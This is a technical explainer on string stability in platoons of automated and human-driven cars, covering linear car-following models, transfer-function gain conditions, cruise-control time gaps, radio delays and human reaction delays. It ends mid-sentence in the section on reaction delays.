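# String stability of platoons that mix automated and human-driven vehicles

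## What does it mean for a line of cars to be string stable?

A line of vehicles in one lane is string stable if a disturbance, such as a brief slowdown, does not grow as it passes from each car to the one behind. Ordinary traffic is often not string stable. For example, a driver near the front brakes lightly, loses a few kilometres an hour and speeds up again. The next driver reacts a moment late and has to brake a little harder to restore the gap, and the driver after that brakes harder still. Thirty cars back, a driver has to stop even though nothing is blocking the road. The slowdown travels backwards along the line while the cars move forwards, so the driver who started it usually never learns of its effect.

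Engineers call such a line a platoon, or a string, and number its vehicles from the front. They are interested in platoons because they can choose how an automated car responds to the car ahead, but not how a person does. Automation alone does not stop disturbances from growing, though. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews a test in which a disturbance of 6 mph grew to 19 mph along a platoon of eight vehicles with commercial cruise-control systems. The last car slowed below the minimum speed at which its system could operate.

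### Plant stability and string stability

Suppose the car ahead holds a constant speed. A follower that starts slightly too close or too fast is plant stable if it settles at that speed and at its proper distance. ("Plant" is the control engineering term for the system being controlled.) Orosz (2016), in *Connected cruise control*, defines plant stability similarly, and defines string stability as the vehicle's ability to reduce fluctuations that arise in the motion of the cars ahead. *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* uses the terms from older traffic research, local and asymptotic stability, respectively.

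A line can have the first property without the second. *Single-file pedestrian dynamics* (2023), a review that covers cars as well as walkers, plots a simulated line of ten followers in which every follower eventually settles after a disturbance, but the disturbance grows from each follower to the next and is much larger by the time it reaches the last.

Human driving seems to have this property. *NOVA* (2026) used symbolic regression, a computer search for formulas that fit data, to extract a car-following law from records of people driving. The law is provably plant stable and slightly string unstable. The paper attributes the instability to the data coming from human drivers, who are known to create jams without any outside cause.

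### A model of one follower

Most of the analysis rests on the assumption that a follower's acceleration depends on the gap, its own speed and the speed of the car ahead. The rule that connects them may be complicated, but a straight-line approximation is good enough close to steady driving, when all the cars share one speed, the gaps stay fixed and every acceleration is zero. Finding this approximation, called linearising, means working out how much the acceleration changes when each of the three quantities changes by a small amount.

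Write yₙ for the distance by which car n is ahead of or behind the place it would occupy in undisturbed driving, and uₙ for the corresponding error in its speed. The linear model is then

acceleration of car n = a1 (yₙ₋₁ − yₙ) − a2 uₙ + a3 uₙ₋₁

Each extra metre of gap adds a1 to the acceleration. Each extra metre per second of the car's own speed subtracts a2, and each extra metre per second of the speed of the car ahead adds a3. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, state that for a sensible driver a1 and a3 are positive and a2 is larger than a3. The reason a2 must be larger is that if both cars speed up equally and the gap stays the same, the gap is now rather short for the speed, and the follower should ease off. Plant stability requires only that a1 and a2 be positive. Bahavarnia and Taha also stress that the model holds only for small disturbances,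 because linearising drops terms that matter once the errors in gap or speed become large.

The next step turns this equation into a statement about what a car passes on. The Laplace transform, a standard device for equations that contain rates of change, replaces "the rate of change of" by multiplication by a variable s. Speed becomes s times position, acceleration becomes s² times position, and the model becomes ordinary algebra:

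s² Yₙ = a1 (Yₙ₋₁ − Yₙ) − a2 s Yₙ + a3 s Yₙ₋₁

Collecting the terms in Yₙ on one side and those in Yₙ₋₁ on the other gives

T(s) = Yₙ / Yₙ₋₁ = (a3 s + a1) / (s² + a2 s + a1)

This is the transfer function, the follower's motion divided by the motion of the car ahead. The same ratio holds for their speeds, because converting position to speed multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same s. Plant stability depends only on the denominator, while string stability also depends on the numerator. The method is old but still used. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), for example, linearises each follower about steady driving and computes its transfer function in the same way.

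### Frequency, gain and the H-infinity norm

Any disturbance, even a single dab on the brakes, is a sum of smooth oscillations, some slow and some fast, so oscillations are a natural test. If the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm, a follower that obeys the linear model settles into the same rhythm, with swings of a different size and some lag. The ratio of the follower's swing to the swing ahead is the gain at that frequency. It equals |T(iω)|, the magnitude of the transfer function at s = iω, where i is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second (one full cycle takes 2π/ω seconds). The follower amplifies the oscillation if the gain is above 1 and damps it if the gain is below 1.

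In this model, the gain always approaches 1 at very low frequencies, since T(0) = a1/a1. This is what we should expect, because when the car ahead permanently changes its speed, the follower ends up at the new speed too. At very high frequencies, the s² term in the denominator dominates and the gain falls towards zero, so the follower hardly responds to rapid changes in the speed of the car ahead. If the gain exceeds 1, it does so at frequencies between these extremes.

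The H-infinity norm of T is the largest gain over all frequencies. Since the gain starts at 1, the norm can never be smaller than 1 here, and the question for a line of identical cars is whether it is larger. If it equals 1, no car amplifies any oscillation, a condition known as strict string stability. (Lines of unlike cars have led researchers to propose weaker definitions.)

A car can be plant stable without being string stable. For example, a follower might aim for the speed at which it would take one second, its time gap, to cover the gap ahead beyond a fixed standstill distance. It corrects any difference between its actual and desired speed over an adjustment time of about one second, and does not respond directly to the speed of the car ahead. Then a1 = 1, a2 = 1 and a3 = 0. The car is plant stable, but its gain reaches about 1.15 for oscillations with a period of about nine seconds,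 so it amplifies them. If the time gap is two seconds instead, a1 drops to 0.5. The gain then never exceeds 1, and is about 0.71 for the nine-second oscillation. As Korbmacher and colleagues explain, this model is plant stable for any positive time gap and adjustment time, but string stable only if the time gap is at least twice the adjustment time.

Even a gain of 1.15 matters, because the motion of each car is the input to the next, so gains multiply down the line. Over 20 identical cars, a gain of 1.05 multiplies an oscillation by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, so a swing of 4 km/h grows to nearly 11 km/h. A gain of 0.95 over the same 20 cars reduces the oscillation to 0.36 of its original size. In the worked case, 20 cars with a one-second time gap enlarge the nine-second oscillation about 18 times, and 20 cars with a two-second gap reduce it to a thousandth. Over 100 cars, a gain of 1.05 would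 turn the 4 km/h swing into one of more than 500 km/h, but the cars would have stopped, and the small-disturbance model would have ceased to apply, long before that. In the eight-vehicle test, the growth from 6 to 19 mph corresponds to roughly 15 to 18 per cent per car, although this is an average rather than a gain in the strict sense, because a real disturbance mixes many frequencies.

This growth can occur without any car's motion becoming unstable. Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017), in *Network Systems and String Stability*, give an example with a1 = 5 and a2 = a3 = 6 in the notation above. A disturbance to the first vehicle dies away however long the line is, but the last vehicle's response peaks far higher in a line of 100 vehicles than in a line of 5. The largest gain of each follower works out at about 1.09, an amplification that a trial with three or four cars could easily miss.

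### Automated followers and the traffic around them

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) automatically follows the vehicle ahead using only the car's own sensors, typically a radar and a speedometer. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data radioed from vehicles ahead, usually their acceleration, so that the follower can respond before the gap visibly changes.

Either system needs a rule for how far back to stay. Most ACC systems keep a constant time gap, so the distance grows in proportion to speed. Human drivers do something similar, with gaps of 1 to 2 seconds, and the international standard for ACC allows 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. In the linear model the time gap is h = (a2 − a3)/a1. A constant-spacing policy keeps the same distance at every speed, which makes h zero and a2 equal to a3, as in the example from Stüdli and colleagues. This policy fits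 more cars onto a road but is hard to make string stable. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, start from the known result that a car which holds a constant distance using only its spacing from the car ahead produces string instability. Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, give an intuition for the difference. Cars that held a constant distance perfectly would all change speed at the same instant, so a disturbance would not shrink as it passed back along the line. A time gap makes each car follow a smoothed version of the motion of the car ahead.

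Engineers would have a fairly well-posed problem if they could design a whole platoon, but on real roads they seldom can. ACC is already common among new cars in the United States. MITRE, an American research organisation, found a market penetration above 50 per cent in data on about 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers, covering model years 2015 to 2023. The mix of cars on the road changes much more slowly. In *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), the Highway Loss Data Institute estimates that 5 per cent of registered American vehicles in 2023 had ACC with lane centring, a more advanced version that also steers, and does not expect the share to reach 95 per cent until some time after 2050. These figures count equipped cars, but a car with ACC is still human-driven whenever its driver leaves the system off.

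Orosz adds that manufacturers sell cars individually, so a design that needs every neighbouring car to carry the same sensors and actuators will stay rare for a long time. Orosz's alternative is connected cruise control, in which one automated car uses data radioed from several cars ahead. People may be driving those cars, and not every car ahead has to transmit. A platoon that contains both automated and human-driven vehicles is called a mixed platoon, and it will be the usual kind for decades to come.

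### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of string stability predates automated vehicles. *Single-file pedestrian dynamics* traces it to the early 1950s, when Reuschel and Pipes analysed lines of road vehicles whose drivers responded without delay. By the end of the decade, others had added reaction delays, found that they make the flow less stable, and settled on the transform methods still in use. *On the equivalence between continuum and car-following models of traffic flow* (2015) uses a test from Chandler and colleagues' 1958 work, which defines a line as string stable if oscillations at every frequency get smaller from one car to the next.

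Control engineers studied the same question for vehicles they meant to automate. In an early scheme by Levine and Athans, the command to each vehicle depended on the position and speed of every vehicle in the string, which required a lot of data when the string was long. In the 1970s, researchers looked for controllers that needed only local information. Peppard (1974), in *String stability of relative-motion PID vehicle control systems*, treated string stability as an important performance criterion for such controllers, and *Decentralized Control of High-Speed Vehicular Strings* (1974) compared what a vehicle can achieve with different sets of inputs. Much of this work was meant for small automated transit vehicles, but *Vehicle-follower longitudinal control for automated transit vehicles* (1977) notes that some of its results also seem to apply to cars on freeways.

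Later work most often cites the definition in Swaroop and Hedrick (1996), *String stability of interconnected systems*. A line of vehicles is string stable if, for any limit on how far a vehicle may depart from steady driving, however small, there is a starting tolerance such that no vehicle ever exceeds the limit when all of them begin within the tolerance. The same tolerance must work for a line of any length. Darbha (1997), a thesis by the same Swaroop also titled *String stability of interconnected systems*, points out that without this requirement any finite line of individually stable vehicles would qualify, including one whose last car needs more braking than its brakes can supply. A stronger version, asymptotic string stability, also requires all the departures to die away.

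This definition concerns the largest momentary error after an imperfect start, whereas the gain concerns sustained oscillations, so the two are not quite equivalent. Darbha objected that earlier work required only that the gain between successive spacing errors stay below 1. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a follower can damp every oscillation and still increase the largest spacing error. The two measures agree when the follower's response to a sudden kick never changes sign, meaning it never overshoots and swings back. *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (2025) favours a family of definitions that covers both imperfect starts and disturbances to the leading vehicle.

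## How is a platoon of identical automated cars shown to be string stable?

If every car in a platoon responds in the same way, and only to the car directly ahead, all the followers have the same transfer function, T. Gains multiply from car to car, so the car n places behind the leader has a gain of |T|ⁿ, which exceeds 1 only if |T| does. Testing one follower therefore shows whether a platoon of any length is string stable.

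The test also covers disturbances that are not regular oscillations. The energy of a disturbance, meaning its square added up over time, equals the combined energy of its component oscillations. A follower that amplifies none of them therefore cannot pass on more energy than it receives. Engineers call this property L2 string stability, after the mathematical name for measuring a disturbance's size in this way.

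### The condition on one car

At s = iω the transfer function of the linear model, still without any reaction delay, becomes

T(iω) = (a1 + i a3 ω) / (a1 − ω² + i a2 ω)

The squared magnitude of a complex number is the square of its real part plus the square of its imaginary part. The gain is therefore at most 1 when

a1² + a3² ω² ≤ (a1 − ω²)² + a2² ω²

Expanding the right-hand side, cancelling a1² and dividing by ω² leaves

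0 ≤ ω² + (a2² − a3² − 2a1)

This has to hold at every frequency, including very low ones where ω² is almost nothing, so the bracket must not be negative:

a2² − a3² − 2a1 ≥ 0

In this model, a plant-stable car that meets this condition damps every oscillation. A car that fails it amplifies all oscillations slower than √(2a1 + a3² − a2²) radians per second and damps the faster ones.

For the earlier example of a follower with a one-second adjustment time, the left-hand side is −1 at a one-second time gap, so the car amplifies any oscillation with a period longer than about 6.3 seconds. At a two-second gap, the left-hand side is exactly zero, so the car just meets the condition.

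### The shortest time gap for adaptive cruise control

A simple ACC system corrects two errors, one in the gap and one in the speed:

acceleration = k1 (gap − h × own speed) + k2 (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

Here the gap excludes the fixed standstill distance, k1 is the gap gain and k2 is the speed-difference gain. (These "gains" are settings of the controller, as distinct from the gain of T.) Matching terms with the linear model gives a1 = k1, a2 = k2 + k1h and a3 = k2. When these go into the condition, the k2² terms cancel and what remains is

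k1h² + 2k2h ≥ 2

For k1 = 1 and k2 = 0.6, the smallest time gap that satisfies this condition is about 0.94 seconds, or 28 metres at 108 km/h. With a gap of 0.5 seconds, the peak gain is about 1.18, for oscillations with a period of nearly nine seconds, and ten such cars in a row enlarge those oscillations fivefold.

Higher gains allow shorter time gaps. Raising k2 to 2 lowers the limit to 0.45 seconds. Raising k2 further would lower the limit more in theory, but delays in real engines, brakes and sensors set a minimum time gap. If the car does not respond to the speed difference (k2 = 0), the limit is √(2/k1), or 1.41 seconds for k1 = 1.

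With a constant-spacing policy, h is zero, so the left-hand side is zero and the condition fails for all values of k1 and k2. For k1 = 1 and k2 = 0.6, the follower nearly doubles the amplitude of oscillations with a period of about 6.8 seconds. Raising k2 to 2 lowers the peak gain to 1.15, and raising it further brings the gain closer to 1, but the gain never reaches 1.

### Why a constant distance fails with any linear controller

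That result covers one formula with two settings, and earlier proofs of string instability had each dealt with a specific control law. A more complex controller might filter its measurements or use past errors. Seiler and colleagues showed that no linear controller can make the platoon string stable if it keeps a constant distance and uses only its spacing from the car ahead.

Informally, suppose the leader speeds up from 20 to 25 m/s. The follower cannot match this instantly, so the gap widens, by 5 metres if the follower is in effect one second late. Under a constant-spacing policy, the follower must close those 5 metres by driving faster than 25 m/s for a while. The car behind it then faces a larger speed change than the follower did, and must also close a widened gap. With a one-second time gap, the follower does not need to exceed 25 m/s, because the desired gap is 5 metres longer at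 25 m/s than at 20 m/s.

The formal proof assumes that all vehicles have the same linear dynamics and use the same control law, and that the desired spacing is constant. The dynamics must also contain two integrators, meaning that a command changes the acceleration, which accumulates into speed, which in turn accumulates into position. Seiler and colleagues concede that every real platoon violates the assumption of identical, linear dynamics to some degree, since cars differ and air resistance is not linear, but they consider it reasonable for studying a whole platoon.

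Write H(s) for the vehicle and K(s) for the controller. Each spacing error is then T times the one ahead of it, where T = HK/(1 + HK). The two integrators make HK infinite at zero frequency, so T(0) = 1. They also make T flat there, meaning that its slope is zero. A theorem from complex analysis, which Middleton and Goodwin had proved in a more general form, then applies to any stable loop of this kind:

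∫₀^∞ ln|T(iω)| / ω² dω ≥ 0

The logarithm is positive at frequencies where the gain is above 1 and negative where it is below 1. No vehicle can follow extremely rapid commands, so |T| falls towards zero at high frequencies and the logarithm is negative there. Positive area must balance this negative area, so the gain must exceed 1 at some other frequency. The division by ω² gives low frequencies much more weight, so modest amplification of slow oscillations can balance strong damping of fast ones. The theorem does not require the peak to be large, but even a small peak makes oscillations near that frequency grow large in a long enough line.

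The paper's worked example uses a vehicle with a 0.1-second actuator lag and a controller close to k1 = 1, k2 = 2. The peak gain is 1.21, at 0.93 radians per second. In a simulation of six cars, 5 metres apart, the leader accelerated from rest to 20 m/s over 12 seconds, and the cars furthest from it had the largest peak spacing errors. Engine and brake commands grow from car to car by the same factor T, so if the platoon gets longer, the trailing cars either reach the limits of their actuators or collide.

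Middleton and Braslavsky (2010), in *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control*, extended the impossibility result to cars that communicate with several others, provided the communication range stays fixed as the line grows. The result also holds for vehicles that differ from one another, within limits on how fast they respond and settle. They note similar dynamics in supply chains, where small changes in demand cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the chain (the "bullwhip effect"). They add that slight amplification may be tolerable if engineers know in advance that the line will be short.

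### Which changes remove the obstacle?

With a time gap of h seconds, T has a slope of −h at zero frequency instead of being flat, so the integral only has to be at least −πh/2. The amount of damping allowed therefore grows in proportion to the time gap, and a very short gap may not be enough. If a car's gain falls off as 1/ω² above 2 radians per second, that fall alone contributes −1 to the integral, so the time gap must be at least 2/π, about 0.64 seconds. This agrees with Middleton and Braslavsky's finding that a sufficiently small time gap does not remove the difficulty.

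Klinge and Middleton (2009) derived a formula for the smallest time gap that guarantees string stability in a line of identical vehicles. Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller*, give a comparable criterion, which can be understood by treating the time gap as a filter added to a constant-spacing loop. The filter divides T by (1 + hs), which reduces the gain by a factor of √(1 + h²ω²). The gap must be long enough for this reduction to cancel the amplification at every frequency. For the controller with the 1.21 peak, the criterion gives a minimum time gap of √2 seconds, or about 1.41 seconds. The lowest frequencies, rather than the peak frequency, require the longest gap because the filter has little effect on slow oscillations.

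A time gap can keep every car's response to a single disturbance within a bound that does not depend on the length of the line. Farnam and Sarlette also studied a stricter definition, which allows disturbances on all the vehicles and limits the total spacing error over the whole line. They found that no combination of time gap and linear controller meets this definition if the controller's response to a constant error stays finite. When the leader changes speed slowly, every follower has almost the same small error, so the total grows as the line gets longer. Integral control, which corrects more strongly the longer an error lasts, removes such persistent errors, and Farnam and Sarlette proved that a suitable controller that includes it meets the stricter definition.

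Another way to make a platoon string stable is to give every follower information about the leader's motion. In the scheme that Seiler and colleagues analysed, each car splits its control effort equally between its spacing from the car ahead and its position relative to the leader. This halves the transfer function between successive spacing errors, so the peak in their example falls from 1.21 to 0.605 and errors shrink as they pass back along the platoon, even when the cars keep a constant distance. The gain from disturbances to errors across the platoon is then at most about five times the gain for a single car, however long the platoon is.

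A car could also follow only the leader. Errors would then not propagate, but the car would do less to correct its distance from the car directly ahead. Any scheme in which cars follow the leader needs a radio network that reaches from the leader to the last car. A car that tracks both the car ahead and the car behind needs no radio, but the same paper proves that a symmetric version of this scheme fails as the platoon grows.

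If each car receives by radio the acceleration of only the car ahead, the platoon can use a shorter time gap, but it still needs one. With a constant distance and a perfect link, a follower that copied the acceleration of the car ahead would have a gain of exactly 1 at every frequency, so disturbances would neither grow nor shrink. But this result depends on exact cancellation, and Farnam and Sarlette prove that string stability cannot be achieved under constant spacing once the design has to cope with an imperfectly known channel.

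### How radio shortens the gap

Take the ACC law above and add k3 times the acceleration of the car ahead, received by radio. Engineers call this a feedforward term, because the car acts on it before any error in gap or speed has built up. The transfer function becomes

T(s) = (k3 s² + k2 s + k1) / (s² + (k2 + k1h) s + k1)

The same steps as before, for k3 between 0 and 1, give the condition

k1h² + 2k2h ≥ 2(1 − k3)

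With k3 = 0, this is the ACC condition. For k1 = 1 and k2 = 0.6, the smallest time gap that satisfies the condition falls from 0.94 seconds without radio to 0.57 seconds with k3 = 0.5 and 0.27 seconds with k3 = 0.8. At 108 km/h, a gap of 0.27 seconds is about 8 metres, compared with 28 metres for 0.94 seconds. With k3 = 1, any positive time gap satisfies the condition.

However, radio messages arrive late. In this model, the limit of 0.27 seconds for k3 = 0.8 still holds for any constant delay up to 0.3 seconds. With k3 = 1, the car passes on fast changes at full strength, and any delay makes it amplify some of them. The model also ignores the time a real car takes to carry out a command, so these figures are more favourable than a designer could expect on the road.

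Many CACC designs therefore smooth the radioed signal before using it. The sender transmits its commanded acceleration, and the receiver passes this through a filter whose time constant equals the time gap h. If the cars are identical and the radio is instantaneous, the vehicle's own dynamics cancel and T is 1/(1 + hs). Its gain is then below 1 at every frequency above zero for any positive h. With radio delay, the cancellation is no longer exact, and string stability again requires a minimum time gap.

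*String-stable CACC design and experimental validation, a frequency-domain approach* (2010) applied this kind of analysis to a car that receives data only from its nearest predecessor. The radio link allowed small distances between cars when the spacing depended on speed, but constant spacing could not guarantee string stability. The experiments used two CACC-equipped vehicles, which is enough to check the response of one follower but not to test the theory's extension of that result to a longer line.

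In *Robust String Stability and Safety of CTH Predictor-Feedback CACC* (Bekiaris-Liberis, 2023), each car uses a model of itself to predict its state at the moment when a delayed command will take effect. If the cars are identical and each also receives the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, the platoon is string stable however long the delay is relative to the time gap. It also remains string stable with some error in the assumed delay.

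In *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies*, Wijnbergen, de Haan and Lefeber (2025) redefine the spacing that a follower should keep. They show that if commands take effect late, a car can keep a conventional time gap perfectly only if it knows the future acceleration of the car ahead, and radio delay makes that impossible. Their spacing policies therefore use the follower's own predicted motion, which it can calculate from commands it has already issued. In the simplest case, the follower aims to reach the current position of the car ahead one actuator delay later, so a "constant" spacing becomes a distance equal to the delay multiplied by the speed. The follower repeats the motion of the car ahead exactly, with a gain of 1, so string stability follows from the spacing policy and the controller only has to track it. In experiments,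 they tested three controllers that need different amounts of information about the car ahead.

### Building the condition into the design

In the method described so far, the designer chooses the gains, calculates T and checks its peak, then changes the gains and repeats the process if the peak is too high. This is manageable with two or three settings, but harder when the controller also has to handle actuator lag, radio delay and signals from several cars. Trudgen (2018) argues for methods that explicitly account for string stability while computing the controller, which avoids ad hoc adjustment afterwards.

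H-infinity synthesis is such a method. The engineer supplies a model of the vehicle, its incoming signals, and the outgoing signals that should stay small. For a follower, the main incoming signal is the motion or command of the car ahead, and the outgoing signals are its own spacing error and its own motion or command. The engineer gives each outgoing signal a weight that depends on frequency, for example to penalise slow spacing errors more than fast ones. An algorithm then searches for a controller that stabilises the car and minimises the largest weighted gain over all frequencies.

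String stability fits this framework because it is itself a limit on an H-infinity norm. If the combined gain to the weighted spacing error and the car's own motion is at most 1 at every frequency, the gain to the motion alone is also at most 1, since adding a second squared term can only increase the total. This limit leaves little margin because the gain to the car's own motion is already 1 at zero frequency. The combined gain there is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the weighted spacing error is zero. Requiring tighter spacing at other frequencies reduces the remaining margin, and if the engineer requires too much, no controller will meet the specification. The usual remedies are to relax the weight or lengthen the time gap.

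Ploeg, Shukla and colleagues (2014) developed a method of this kind for CACC in *Controller synthesis for string stability of vehicle platoons*, with L2 string stability as an explicit design requirement. They designed string-stable controllers both for cars that receive data from one vehicle ahead and for cars that receive it from two. They report that using data from two vehicles is particularly effective when the communication delay is larger. A plausible reason is that data from the second car ahead then arrives after a single radio delay, without waiting for the car in between to respond and transmit. They validated the designs on a platoon of three passenger cars.

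The algorithm guarantees the norm only for the vehicle model and delay that the engineer specified. In the designs above, that delay is usually a constant or a worst case, whereas real radio delays vary.

### Random radio delays behind a human leader

In *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays*, Aguilera, Jaque and colleagues (2026) consider a platoon with a person driving the first car and CACC in all the others. The followers use the filtered design described above, with a time gap of 0.6 seconds. Each car transmits its commanded acceleration when the value has changed significantly, and at least every 200 milliseconds. Every message arrives after a random delay, and the receiver holds the previous value until the new one arrives.

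An earlier worst-case analysis by Dolk and colleagues guarantees string stability for this kind of system only if no message is ever more than 26 milliseconds late, so even a rare slower message voids the guarantee. The new paper instead uses "expected" L2 string stability. For any given signal from the car ahead, the energy of the follower's control signal, averaged over the random delays, must be no greater than the energy of the signal ahead. This guarantee is weaker because it rules out amplification only on average, and an unlucky run of late messages may still cause amplification on a particular occasion.

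The proof tracks a quantity that behaves like stored energy. Between radio events, this quantity may rise no faster than the rate at which energy comes in from the car ahead minus the rate at which it goes out. When a car sends a message, the delay is random. The stored energy may jump up if the delay is long or down if it is short, but it must not rise on average. If the platoon starts in steady driving, adding up these changes shows that the expected outgoing energy cannot exceed the incoming energy.

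The requirement on the jumps reduces to a test of whether the average of tan(6.58 v) over the delay distribution is at most 0.26, where v is the delay in seconds. The tangent is small for short delays but grows without bound as v approaches 238 milliseconds, so every message's delay must stay below that limit. Within that limit, frequent short delays can compensate for a few long ones.

| Delay distribution | Longest delay | Average delay | Passes the test? | String stable in simulation? |
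|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 55 ms | 27.5 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform | 180 ms | 90 ms | No | Yes |
| Exponential, cut off | 180 ms | 34 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Gamma, cut off | 180 ms | 36 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Always the same | 180 ms | 180 ms | No | Yes |
| Exponential, cut off | 500 ms | 96 ms | No | Yes |
| Uniform | 500 ms | 250 ms | No | No |
| Gamma, cut off | 500 ms | 283 ms | No | No |
| Always the same | 500 ms | 500 ms | No | No |

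The new guarantee allows many messages to be delayed beyond the old limit of 26 milliseconds. In simulations with 15 followers and 100 runs for each delay distribution, slightly more than half of the messages exceed that limit when delays are uniform up to 55 milliseconds. Nearly half exceed it when delays are exponential with a maximum of 180 milliseconds, and the platoon still passes the test. Averaging accounts for only part of the improvement, because the same test would accept a constant delay of up to about 39 milliseconds.

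A platoon can also fail the test and still be string stable. Three of the delay distributions that fail it were string stable in the simulations, including one with delays of up to half a second. A more serious concern is the assumption that delays are independent, both from one message to the next and from one pair of cars to another. A congested radio channel would probably slow many messages at once, and the averages would then predict less accurately what happens in any one stretch of driving.

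The human leader does not complicate the proof, because Aguilera and colleagues treat the driver's braking and accelerating as an outside signal and require only that its total energy be finite. They therefore need no model of the driver's behaviour, and leave one to future work to describe which manoeuvres a leader may make.

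## What does a human driver's reaction delay do to the cars behind?

A person driving the first car of a platoon can start a disturbance, and a person further back also passes disturbances on after a delay. Before braking, a driver has to notice the brake lights ahead, judge how the speed is changing, decide to brake and move a foot (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions*).

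### The first models with a delay

Chandler, Herman and Montroll (1958), in *Traffic Dynamics*, assumed that a driver responds only to the difference in speed between the two cars:

acceleration at time t = λ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed), both taken at time t − τ

Here τ is the reaction delay and λ is the driver's sensitivity, in 1/second. In the notation of the linear model, a1 = 0 and a2 = a3 = λ.

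The behaviour of this model depends only on λτ, the product of the driver's response strength and delay, so increasing either makes the traffic less stable. A second *Traffic Dynamics* paper (Herman and co-authors, 1959) derived stability criteria for a single follower and for a whole line, and Rothery's *Car Following Models* gives the limits for both. A single follower settles without oscillating if λτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), oscillates but still settles up to π/2 (about 1.57), and oscillates with growing amplitude above π/2. A long line damps oscillations at every frequency only if λτ is below 1/2, a much lower limit than the π/2 for a single follower.

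The limit of 1/2 on λτ comes from requiring a gain of at most 1, which in this model means ω ≥ 2λ sin ωτ. For slow oscillations, sin ωτ is almost equal to ωτ, so the condition becomes λτ ≤ 1/2. Faster oscillations also meet the condition under this limit, because sin ωτ is always smaller than ωτ.

When λτ is between 1/2 and π/2, every driver can follow the car ahead, but disturbances grow as they pass down the line. Rothery shows a simulation of nine cars, 12 metres apart, with λτ = 0.8. The leader slows by 8 km/h over two seconds and then returns to its original speed. About 24 seconds after the leader first brakes, the seventh and eighth cars collide.

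Chandler and colleagues also measured eight male drivers on a one-mile test track. The average delay was about 1.5 seconds and the average sensitivity about 0.37 per second, so their product was roughly 0.55. They concluded that people drive "on the verge of instability". But individual drivers varied widely. In Rothery's table of the results, the products range from 0.19 to more than 1, and half of the drivers exceed the limit.

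In *On the Stability of Traffic Flow*, Kometani and Sasaki (1958) modelled drivers who choose their speed based on the gap τ seconds earlier, rather than on the speed difference, with a time gap of n times the delay. They found that the line damps every oscillation if n is greater than 2. This is equivalent to Chandler and colleagues' limit, λτ < 1/2. In the speed-difference model, when the whole line changes its speed by 1 m/s, each gap ends up changing by 1/λ metres. So 1/λ corresponds to the time gap, and λτ < 1/2 means that the time gap is more than twice the delay.

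### How long is the delay?

Later figures are mostly below 1.5 seconds. *Dynamics of Heterogeneous Connected Vehicle Systems* (Li and Orosz, 2016) gives a typical range of 0.4 to 1.0 seconds for human drivers. *Delayed Car-Following Dynamics for Human and Robotic Drivers* (Orosz, Moehlis and Bullo, 2011) gives about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for people and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for computer-controlled vehicles. *Robust Design of Connected Cruise Control Among Human-Driven Vehicles* (Hajdu, Ge and colleagues, 2019) uses a driver delay of 0.9 seconds, identified from experiments. That figure covers both the person's reaction and the time the car takes to carry out the command, and string stability depends on this total.

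In emergency braking, the reaction time is the time from the appearance of a hazard to the driver's response. *Synthesizing Follow-Up Drive Data for Enhanced Road Safety* (2024) models it as a random variable with a gamma distribution, because it depends heavily on how critical the situation is and on the driver's physical and mental state. A reaction time from emergency braking is a poor guide to τ, because in ordinary car following the driver makes small, continual corrections behind a car they are already watching.

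The reaction delay also differs from the lag that an observer sees between two cars. A follower typically repeats the motion of the car ahead about a second later, but Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Delay of Vehicle Motion in Traffic Dynamics*, found a lag of about that size in a model whose drivers react instantly. In this "optimal velocity" model, the driver aims for a speed that suits the gap, like the earlier follower with a one-second adjustment time. A change ahead has to alter the gap before the follower's speed changes much, and this alone takes about a second. For slow changes, the lag equals the time gap, whatever the reaction delay.

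*Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay* (1998), a follow-up by the same group, added a reaction delay to drivers whose other settings had been fitted to data from Japanese motorways. Delays of up to 0.2 seconds made little difference, and their effect was similar to making the drivers slightly less sensitive. At 0.22 seconds, small clusters of congestion formed that might never have dispersed. Above 0.44 seconds, a car could no longer settle behind a leader at constant speed, so it had lost plant stability as well.

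That result does not show that human delays are harmless, because Bando and colleagues assumed a reaction delay of the order of 0.1 seconds, well below the ranges above. They also gave their drivers a high sensitivity of 2 per second. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, these drivers could not follow another car at all. A model of human driving therefore needs either a gentler response or a way to compensate for the delay.

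### The gain test with a delay

The general linear model responds to the gap as well as to both speeds. To include the delay, let the acceleration at each moment depend on all three quantities as they were τ seconds earlier. Under the Laplace transform, a delay of τ multiplies a signal by e^(−sτ), so the transfer function becomes

T(s) = (a3 s + a1) e^(−sτ) / (s² + (a2 s + a1) e^(−sτ))

At s = iω, the factor e^(−sτ) has a magnitude of 1, so it shifts an oscillation in time without changing its size. If it appeared only in the numerator, it would do no harm, because the follower would make the same movements a little later. It does harm because it also appears in the denominator, which means that drivers correct errors in their own speed and position late and keep correcting after the error has gone.

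Multiplying the numerator and denominator by e^(sτ) and taking squared magnitudes, as in the case without delay, shows that the gain is at most 1 when

a1² + a3² ω² ≤ (a1 − ω² cos ωτ)² + (a2 ω − ω² sin ωτ)²

The same simplification then leaves

ω² − 2a1 cos ωτ − 2a2 ω sin ωτ + a2² − a3² ≥ 0

This must hold at every frequency ω. Without a delay, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the test reduces to the earlier condition, which needed checking only at very low frequencies.

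At very low frequencies the delay makes no difference, since cos ωτ is then almost 1 and ω sin ωτ is almost 0. The limit there is still a2² − a3² − 2a1 ≥ 0. As the frequency rises from zero, the left-hand side of the test is approximately

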